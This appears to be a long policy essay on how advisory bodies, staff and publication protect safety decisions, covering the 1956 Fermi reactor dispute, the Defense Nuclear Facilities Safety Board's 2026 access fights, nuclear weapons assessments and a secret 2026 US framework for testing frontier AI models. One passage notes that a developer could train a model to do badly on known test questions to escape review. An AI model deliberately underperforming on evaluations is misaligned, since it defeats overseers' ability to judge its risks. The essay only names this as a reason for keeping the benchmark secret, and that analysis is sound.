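| Annual weapons assessment | Laboratory directors, their challenge teams and a military commander | Two cabinet secretaries, the president and Congress, all in secret | For a director, the contractor that runs the laboratory |

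### The Fermi reactor report of 1956

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi plant on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The plant would use a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Nobody had run one of that size, and a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months earlier. The safety committee had already written to the Commission in July 1955 because the design was new, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962).

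In June 1956 the committee reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public, though it did not say that the reactor was unsafe. It recommended more experiments and doubted that they would provide answers in time for the companies' schedule.

The Commission had strong reasons to go ahead. Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as to regulate it, and the Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to build the reactors. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, firmly supported that policy. The Commission withheld the committee's report as internal advice, although it was not a military secret.

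Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, revealed the committee's doubts to members of Congress that summer. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, asked for the report. The Commission offered to share it if his committee kept it confidential, but Anderson refused. On 4 August the Commission issued a construction permit over Murray's dissent. The companies could start building but could not operate the reactor until they had satisfied the Commission that it was safe.

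Murray could speak up partly because the law let the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The members of the safety committee had no such protection, and they did not take their doubts to Congress themselves. Murray's protection lasted only until his term ended in June 1957, and Eisenhower did not reappoint him. A commissioner in his position today would probably not have even that protection, because of the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Slaughter*.

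### The 1957 law, the court case and the accident

Anderson responded by writing the safety committee into law. The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, best known for limiting the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, also made the committee a permanent body with up to fifteen members. The committee had to review every application for a power reactor, and the Commission had to publish the committee's reports, except for classified parts. The Act also required a public hearing on each application.

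The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards soon used the new procedure. On 5 November 1957 it reported on a proposed test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio. The first sentence of its report, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), cites the amended law. The Commission could still reject the committee's advice, but the public would now know if it did.

Three trade unions challenged the Fermi permit. A federal appeals court ruled in 1960 that the Commission should have made a firm finding on safety before letting construction begin. In 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. It held that the Commission could leave the final safety finding until the companies applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that by then the companies would have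 spent millions, and the momentum would favour them over the public.

The committee reviewed the plant again in 1962, when it considered a request to run the reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its intended power. The reactor began operating the following year.

On 5 October 1966 a metal plate, fitted as an extra safety feature, came loose inside the reactor and blocked the flow of sodium. Some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed for good two years later.

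The accident showed that the reactor could fail in a way its designers had not planned for, and that the protection around it could contain a failure of that size. The committee was right in 1956 that too little was known, but the accident does not prove this, because ten more years of work had gone into the plant by the time the fuel melted.

Murray's disclosure did not stop the permit. It mainly affected later applications, because it gave Congress a reason to pass a law making the committee's reports public. That law did not open the Commission's own files. In 1979 Weston Vivian of the University of Michigan was still asking for an "insiders" report on what had happened at Fermi in 1966. Felton (1979), an official at the agency that had taken over reactor licensing, replied that a search of the old records had found one, and enclosed a copy.

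### What the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can do

The weapons plants stayed closed to outside safety reviewers for three more decades. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the government shielded them from independent oversight during the Cold War so they could make as many weapons as possible, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after revelations of reckless operations. The Department of Energy both owns the plants and regulates their safety, and the Board is the only independent government body that oversees it in both roles.

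The five members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) need Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) bars them from having any significant financial relationship with the Department of Energy or its contractors. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates for the president. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, counted more than 150 facilities under the Board's oversight and about 90 staff. Ten staff worked full-time at five sites and sent weekly reports to headquarters.

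The Board's main tool is a formal recommendation, which follows a fixed procedure:

1. The Board sends the energy secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version.
2. It publishes the final recommendation and invites comments from the public.
3. The secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 with the Board's permission, to accept or reject it and publish the response.
4. If the secretary rejects any part, the Board repeats or revises its advice. The secretary must then make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
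5. If the secretary accepts, the department writes a plan and normally has a year to carry it out.

When the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president makes the decision instead. Published documents contain no classified details.

The Board cannot fine anyone, close a plant or hold up the construction of a new one. It can legally require the energy secretary to report to it, including on classified matters. In 2019 it recommended safety improvements at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The department rejected the advice, and the Board later required a yearly report on how well the plant was protecting workers nearby from an accident such as a fire after an earthquake. In April 2026 the department missed the deadline for that report, according to a letter from DNFSB (2026) to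 Energy Secretary Chris Wright.

### The 2018 dispute over access

All of this depends on the Board being able to see what happens at the plants. The 1988 law entitled the Board to "ready access" to whatever it considered necessary, and for thirty years the department mostly provided that access.

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the Board. Officials said the old manual had confused the role of the department, which is responsible for safety, with that of its advisers. Their criticism had some basis, because the manual said the Board could accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the statute does not give it. But GAO found that the new order also restricted access to information in ways the statute did not allow. The Board's chairman complained that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" the Board's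 ability to do its job. The department replied that the order gave instructions only to its own staff and did not interfere with the Board's work.

The Board held two public hearings on the order in 2018, and Congress changed the law in December 2019. The amendments did four main things:

- They confirmed that the Board's work covers the safety of employees and contractors at the plants, as well as the public outside.
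- They strengthened the promise to "prompt and unfettered access", and let the secretary refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need it for the job.
- They confirmed that the Board may see internal deliberations, by forbidding it to publish them.
- They required both the Board and the secretary to report every refused written request to Congress twice a year.

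The department replaced the order in June 2020. In 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how access should work, as GAO had recommended.

The Board objected in public, auditors examined the objection, and Congress acted on it within nineteen months. The Board could discuss the dispute openly without revealing weapons secrets because it was about access to meetings and documents. The Board's first report under the new law, DNFSB's *Report to Congress* (2020), listed one refusal in the second half of 2019. The department had kept the Board's staff out of deliberations on the safety of nuclear explosives at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons.

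### A board with one member

The 2019 law also stopped members from staying on after their terms expired, which later weakened the Board. It made an exception where a departure would leave the Board without its quorum of three.

The Board's chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his second term on 18 October. The exception could not keep him in office because the Board had already lost its quorum. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that his departure left Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) had warned in September that a single member would have limited authority.

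The statute lets the chair make recommendations and open investigations for up to a year without a quorum, provided another member agrees. Lee was the only member after October 2025, and the year ran out in January 2026. From then on the Board could offer "only nonbinding advice", in GAO's words, quoted by The Spokesman-Review. The Board's recommendations had never bound the secretary to act, but it had now lost the power to make the secretary answer in public.

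To limit the damage, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff before he left, including the power to require reports from the department, according to ExchangeMonitor. The staff also kept working. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, notes that the Board sent the department a report on the plutonium plant at Los Alamos shortly before Summers left.

The law gives the president 180 days after a term expires to nominate a successor or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The deadline for Summers's seat was in mid-April 2026. A president who misses the deadline need only keep sending explanations at least every 90 days. In November the White House had still not nominated enough people to fill the Board, according to the Arms Control Association.

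No evidence has emerged that the White House left the seats empty to weaken the Board. It may have had other priorities, and the Board was already short of members before 2020. Whatever the reason, the empty seats weakened the Board, as they did Brazil's Anvisa. A president can weaken such a body by leaving seats empty, without having to dismiss anyone or give reasons to a court.

### The access cuts of 2026

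In January 2026 DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had not formally refused any of its requests in the previous six months, although it had answered many late. On 10 March two senior officials sent the department's site managers a memo with new instructions. Managers who thought a request might fall outside the Board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. The memo also barred them from giving the Board draft safety rules or other internal deliberations.

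By July the Board was reporting the worst access problems in its history. DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months, along with a longer list of requests that the department had not answered. The cuts had already affected particular reviews:

- The Board's staff wanted to examine the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex. A faulty tester could send current into a weapon. The staff had asked for 33 documents, but on 11 March the department paused the review to consider whether the Board had any right to conduct it.
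- The department had exempted two facilities at Pantex permanently from its basic nuclear safety rules. It refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind those exemptions, saying they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".
- At the Nevada site, where scientists run experiments with nuclear materials, the staff lost access to databases and safety meetings. They also stopped receiving the schedule of upcoming experiments.

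The exemptions at Pantex are the kind of decision that a buffer is meant to test. The department set aside a written standard for two facilities, and the Board could not see why. The reasons may be sound, but nobody outside the department can see the technical reviews needed to check them.

The memo sets out the department's case. The Board is an adviser, not a regulator, and the secretary is the one who has to answer for an accident. Officials may be less frank in drafts if they know outsiders will read them. The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's functions, and many buildings at these sites have nothing to do with nuclear defence.

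Most of these points are fair, but they do not justify the refusals. The statute gives the Board access to whatever it considers necessary. Since 2019 the statute has allowed only two grounds for refusal, and a document's draft status is not one of them. Under the sentence that follows the exclusion for weapons, the Board "shall have access to any information on atomic weapons" that it needs for its work. The Board's lawyer raised these objections with the department's lawyers on 18 March and had received no reply by the end of April.

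Some officials also cited the Board's lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. Still, the department could make this argument only because the Board had empty seats.

Congress knows about the refusals in detail because the 2019 law requires the Board to report them. That requirement, part of the response to the earlier dispute, has worked as intended, but the law sets no penalty for refusing, and publicity has not restored the access. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that in late November the Board still could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or the Nevada databases. The Board can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them, but it would then be taking another part of the executive branch to court.

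The public is also getting less information. On 23 July, ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026) reported that the Board had stopped publishing many of its routine safety reports, at least temporarily.

The department was also changing the standards themselves. In August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four others. It said it was replacing box-ticking with accountability for results. In a November letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the department's inspector general was asked to find out whether contractors had influenced the changes and whether anyone had assessed the risks. The department may revise its own rules, but the Board's job includes advising on them, and the Board had asked for the drafts in March and not received them.

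### The annual assessment of nuclear weapons

The directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, not the Board, judge whether the weapons themselves are safe and reliable. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so the directors have to rely on inspections, experiments and computer models. Congress wrote the present system into law in December 2002, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US statutes.

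The current text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, sets out a yearly cycle:

1. Each director assesses the weapons for which the laboratory is responsible, with help from a "red team" whose job is to challenge the findings.
2. By 1 December the director sends a report to the energy secretary and to a joint council of defence and energy officials. The report must say whether any problem can be resolved only by an underground nuclear test. The military commander in charge of nuclear forces sends a separate report to the defence secretary and the council.
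3. By 1 February the two secretaries pass every report to the president "without change". They can add comments of their own.
4. By 15 March the president forwards everything to Congress, again with any comments.
5. If the president does not, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by 30 March.

A secretary who disagrees with a director cannot change the report and has to object openly, in a separate document that the president and Congress will read alongside the original. The briefing in the last step also makes it pointless for a president to withhold an unwelcome report. The reactor committee of 1956 did not have such an automatic route to Congress, and neither does the Board.

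Each red team must include experts from both of the other laboratories. These experts know the science but do not work for the director they are challenging, and they may be keen to find a rival's mistakes. The law also allows, but does not require, the department to set up "dual validation" teams, in which weapons experts from one design laboratory make their own calculations about one of the other's warheads. These teams can see all the data from past underground tests and run their own experiments.

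The red team's findings have less protection than the director's. The team reports to the director, who includes "a concise summary" of its findings in the annual report. A secretary cannot alter what the director writes, but the director decides how to summarise the team's findings. Congress could fix this by requiring the laboratories to attach the team's full report.

### Whether the directors are candid

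The law keeps all these reports classified, so outsiders cannot compare what a director wrote with what the laboratory knew. They can only look at the incentives, which conflict. A director may not want to admit to a flaw in a weapon that the laboratory designed, but flaws also bring in money for research and repairs, which is a reason to exaggerate them. The question about testing is the most political. A president who wants a test ban would not welcome a report that a test is necessary, but one who wants to resume testing might.

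Congress has worried about pressure on the directors. An earlier version of a related law, quoted by Counsel Stack, barred the president's representatives from acting against a director for giving the president or Congress individual views on the weapons. Congress rewrote that provision in 2013. According to a mandate reproduced by CustomsMobile, Congress had also set up an outside panel in the late 1990s to review the annual process, including its conclusions and long-term adequacy. John Foster, a former director of Livermore, chaired the panel.

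At least one director has contradicted a president in public. In October 1999, when President Clinton was asking the Senate to approve a treaty banning all nuclear tests, Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, told senators that he had serious reservations about giving up testing. The Senate rejected the treaty within days, and Robinson kept his job until 2005. But the Senate majority already opposed the treaty, so he had powerful allies. A director whose warning had no support in Washington would be taking a bigger risk.

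The legal protection may do little to reduce that risk. Private contractors run the laboratories and employ the directors, and the Energy Department awards the contracts. A secretary unhappy with a director could press the contractor to replace them without mentioning the assessment.

### The case against relying on cleared insiders

Critics of review by security-cleared advisers argue that insiders share the outlook of the programme they judge. Few people outside the weapons laboratories know how to assess a warhead, and most of them learned how inside one. Reviewers with that training may be slow to question an assumption that everyone in the field was taught, even if they quickly spot a bad calculation.

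Reviewers who share blind spots catch fewer flaws than their number suggests. Suppose each of three experts has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But suppose one flaw in five is of a kind that none of them has been trained to notice. Each expert could still miss 30 per cent of flaws overall, but about 20 per cent would now get past all three. A fourth expert with the same training would barely help, whereas someone from a different field might notice some of the flaws the others miss.

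The three cases only partly support this criticism. The members of the reactor committee came from the nuclear world and wanted the technology to succeed, yet they told the Commission something it did not want to hear. The Board's staff have spent their careers on nuclear safety and have repeatedly fought the department. Insiders do disagree about technical questions within the programme, but they are less likely to ask whether the programme should be taking the risk at all, and their legal duties do not include that question. The Board advises on how to run the plants safely, and the directors report on the condition of the weapons.

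Another problem is that advisers can depend on the programme for work. The same department funds all three laboratories, so a red-team expert who embarrasses another laboratory may also embarrass the department that pays for his or her own research. Board members are better protected because they cannot have significant financial ties to the department or its contractors while they serve, but the rule does not cover the jobs they held before or will want afterwards. A stricter rule would shrink the small pool of candidates, and the Board already cannot fill its seats.

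The programme can also control who sees secret information. The energy secretary grants the clearances that the Board's staff need, and the lack of a clearance is one of the two lawful grounds for refusing them information. There is no sign that the department has used clearances against the Board, but the government has used them against an adviser before. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee and opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, the Commission under Strauss revoked his clearance after hearings that examined that advice and his past links with communists. He never advised the government on nuclear secrets again. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, fifty-five years after his death.

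## The secret US framework for testing AI models

The closest publicly known thing to a classified government AI programme is a scheme for testing private companies' models. President Trump created it in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. It covers "frontier" models, the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The test for whether a model falls under the scheme is classified, and the final decision is made by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes.

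### What the order provides

Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with defending computer systems against attack. Section 3 set up the testing scheme and gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to have it ready.

Section 3(a) directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. Developers learn the results "as appropriate".

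Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides can then choose "trusted partners" who get the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer.

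Section 3(c) of the order bars reading the framework as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under a later clause, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

The order sets a threshold for which models the government examines, but it does not say how safe a model must be for release or what happens if the examination goes badly. This is consistent with a voluntary scheme, in which the government cannot approve or block a release. But an NSA analyst who thinks a model is dangerous has no public rule to cite, whereas FDA staff could cite the vaccine criteria in December 2020.

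The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive model details in federal computer systems also gives hackers a new target.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, also evaluated models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and until June it published reports on some of them. About a week after Trump signed the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The reports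 had not resumed by early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

CAISI was in a weak position to resist. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. The unit also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

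In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

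Some observers think working closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the AI industry. Nobody has produced evidence that officials have changed a finding, but the halt to publication removed the easiest way to detect such a change.

### The Anthropic shutdown and the release of GPT-5.6

The government restricted two companies' models before it had finished the framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models that summer. The government imposed it through an export-control order, a legal tool normally used to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Customers had no warning and no published procedure for regaining access. The Congressional Research Service describes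 the action as a requirement to suspend access to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities".

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model under restricted access for two of those eight weeks. By early August, the government had approved about 100 organisations for access to frontier models but had not published how it chose them.

The shutdown makes it harder to believe that the companies' cooperation is voluntary. De Mooy suspects that they cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company loses 1 unit for each day a new model is delayed and 5 for each day it goes without its existing models. It would then lose 30 units to a full 30-day review and 95 to a nineteen-day shutdown. The company should volunteer if it thinks that refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than about 32 percentage points. Officials would not have to threaten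 anyone, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

### A finished framework that nobody can read

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not.

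Two days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

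### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the US public-records law, and sued on 1 September. Its complaint called the scheme a "secret de facto regulatory regime", Law360 reported in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The defendants are two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) on the group's website.

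The first response came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in it beyond the fact that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. The group then narrowed its request to four items:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws;
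- the names of the trusted partners;
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

The government had reached an agreement with the group in September, but it still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

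| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, offered as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same statute, commercial secrets |

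The index listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

According to these descriptions, the earliest message about trusted partners dates from 36 days before the framework, so officials were deciding who could have early access before the rules were finished. The government also explained that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. A hospital or bank that is not already a customer of an AI company may therefore find it hard to become a trusted partner.

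The national security exemption protects only classified information, but the framework was unclassified according to the August report. Officials may have classified the document later, or the report may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and no ruling or release appears to have become public since.

The withheld record on legal authority may matter less than it seems. Allen argues that the process has no legal basis, but the government needs very little authority to accept a company's voluntary offer of access. It would need much more to make companies take part.

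### The government's reasons for secrecy

The letter of 30 October stated that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them and escape the designation.

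There is also a case for keeping the list of trusted partners secret, because publishing it would show foreign spies which companies have early access to a powerful hacking tool. Developers may also refuse to share customer lists or unreleased models if a records request could expose them.

These reasons do not easily justify withholding the whole framework. A foreign government would learn little about the NSA's methods from the maximum length of a review or the procedure for challenging one. The government says it cannot separate any releasable part from the rest of the seven pages. A judge would have to read the document to find out whether this is true.

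### Which of the five buffers exist

| Buffer | On the public record | Protection for a decision on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside advisers | No panel reviews individual models; the president's science council is preparing a general report on AI risks | Little or none |
| Career staff | NSA and CAISI staff have roles in the scheme, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered | Unknown |
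| Published criteria and data | The order is public; the threshold, framework and results are not | None |
| Industry promises | Leading developers joined a voluntary safety pact in September | Weak |
| Press scrutiny | Leaks and the lawsuit have exposed parts of the procedure | Partial |

Career staff may be doing careful work, but secrecy keeps them from using their best defense against political pressure, which is to make their findings public. An NSA analyst could resign in protest over a model, as Peter Marks threatened to do over a vaccine, but could not lawfully reveal the model's score. CAISI staff can no longer rely on a published report to put their findings on record.

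The industry pact is harder for outsiders to check than the vaccine makers' pledge was. Trump asked AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them, according to ABC News. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes an Accord on Super Intelligence involving six developers, which is presumably the same pact. That plan may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards.

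That body would need permission from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October, Trump put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, alongside the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An industry standard that depends on a political appointee's permission offers little protection from political pressure.

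AI companies may also have less commercial reason for caution than the vaccine makers had. An AI developer usually wants to release its model quickly, and if a president wants the same thing, the company has no reason to hold back its application.

Reporters have done better than the other buffers, since most of what outsiders know about the orders to CAISI comes from leaks to the press. But no leak has yet revealed the threshold, so if officials changed it for a particular model, reporters could not show that they had.

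The order also gives Congress no regular role. Hickok points out that it doesn't require an unclassified summary for lawmakers or involve the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Lawmakers can still ask questions and request audits, as they did over the nuclear weapons plants, but they first have to know that something is worth asking about.

### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that the government should be able to examine a model with dangerous cyber skills before its release. Her complaint is that officials have kept too much discretion. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions:

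1. What makes a model covered? She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that count, the evidence it needs and the steps the NSA's director follows. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review.
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out? The order allows up to 30 days but does not define when the clock starts or whether officials can extend it. De Mooy would let the developer release the model at the deadline unless the government invoked a specific legal power.
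3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria? She calls the present list of about 100 organisations an industrial policy without accountability, because researchers and small firms have no way to negotiate a place on it.
4. What can a developer do about a wrong decision? She proposes a written explanation, with narrow redactions for security, and an appeal to a different authority.
5. What will the public learn, and when? She asks for yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, a summary for Congress, and prompt notice whenever a review ends in a restriction.

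De Mooy's most debatable proposal is to release a model by default. This would prevent officials from blocking a company indefinitely by never deciding. But a developer could use up the time by giving poor access, or the NSA could find a worrying result on the last day. De Mooy partly answers these objections by allowing a short, fixed delay while officials gather more evidence. She would also require written reasons for every outcome, which would make it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

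Her fifth proposal would require the least disclosure. If the government reported that nine reviews had taken about ten days each and a tenth had taken 40, Congress would know which case to investigate, but readers would learn nothing about the test. De Mooy also wants missed reports to have consequences, such as a duty to notify an inspector general or an expiry date for the scheme. The energy department's continued refusals to the nuclear safety board show why a duty to report may not be enough.

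All five questions concern individual models, which De Mooy considers a weakness. Companies increasingly run groups of AI agents that share tools and data, and a group may be able to do things that none of its models can do alone. A review that tests one model at a time could miss the danger.

### Public thresholds with secret test methods

Export controls offer a precedent for publishing part of a security standard. De Mooy notes that for decades the US has published which products its export rules cover. The threshold for encryption was the key length in bits, and for computer hardware it was a measure of performance. A company could check its own product against the threshold to learn whether it needed to deal with the government, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

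This arrangement uses a public number to set in advance who must submit to review, but keeps the review method secret to protect what the reviewers know. The AI framework keeps secret both who must submit and how the review works. Because the number is public, competitors could notice if officials let an obviously covered product through without review.

The encryption precedent fits AI imperfectly. An engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, and anyone can count the bits. But developers have to discover a model's hacking skill by testing it, and the result depends on the tasks and tools that the testers give the model.

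Legislators have therefore often used computing power as a substitute. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and an earlier Californian bill both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations during training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Companies know roughly how much computing a model will use before they train it, but that amount is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given skill every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, putting it well below the American threshold with the same abilities. Further training after the main run can also add dangerous skills with little extra computing.

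De Mooy proposes using the public number only as a first screen. Models above it would go to the classified tests, and officials would update the number and watch for later changes to a model. This would make it harder to exempt a favoured company from review. It would do less to protect the final decision to clear or restrict a model, which would still rest on secret results.

The Anthropic shutdown also shows a limit of the precedent, because a published threshold restrains officials only if they cannot reach the same result through another order. The government used export controls, the same system that has the public thresholds, yet De Mooy found no published criteria for that decision.

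### Independent assessors and control over access

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the policy research group Federation of American Scientists, argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch an error. Keeping the threshold secret makes this worse, because the director could change it without outsiders knowing. If a model scored 75 against a threshold of 70, the director could raise the threshold to 80 and leave the model out.

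The group proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which are non-government laboratories that work mainly for federal agencies. Its candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

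This would improve on the present scheme because a second team could find the first team's mistakes. The centres are independent of AI companies, but they already work for the government agencies whose judgement they would be checking, and a centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. The plan would protect a standard better if the assessors' findings also went to someone the NSA does not control, such as a congressional committee. The published criteria for partners don't have this weakness, and would let a rejected hospital or university see whether officials had treated it fairly.

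Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on policy at OpenAI, objects to giving intelligence agencies this role at all. Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* quotes him warning of "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated". He thinks moving the tests from civilian bodies to intelligence agencies could let a few secretive institutions control who may use the best AI, with serious consequences for civil liberties. He estimates, from his own impression and not an official count, that about 15 people are improvising the policy.

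Ball's warning calls for caution because his employer would profit from fewer limits on releases, though he says he would object whichever party held the White House. The agencies' own interests support part of his argument. The defence department, which includes the NSA, has requested $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems in its 2027 budget, so it is a major customer of the industry it helps to oversee.

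The order does not go as far as Ball fears. It rules out mandatory licensing and asks developers to help choose the trusted partners. The NSA has reportedly respected Anthropic's ban on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. But the shutdown showed that the government can cut off access when it wants to, regardless of the voluntary framework.

### What outsiders cannot judge

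Nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the tests measure danger well, how many models have gone through them, or whether officials have ever overruled the staff who ran them. The messages about trusted partners suggest that the government has treated at least one model as covered, but the index does not identify it.

Anthropic lost its frontier models for nineteen days, while OpenAI had a two-week restricted release. Anthropic's model may have been more dangerous. But the company had also quarrelled with the defence department over the use of its technology, and that may have influenced the decision. Hickok quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's boast that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". Both explanations fit the public facts. To choose between them, an investigator would need both models' scores, the threshold in force at the time and the record of who asked for the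 shutdown.

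## Which buffers a classified government AI programme could use

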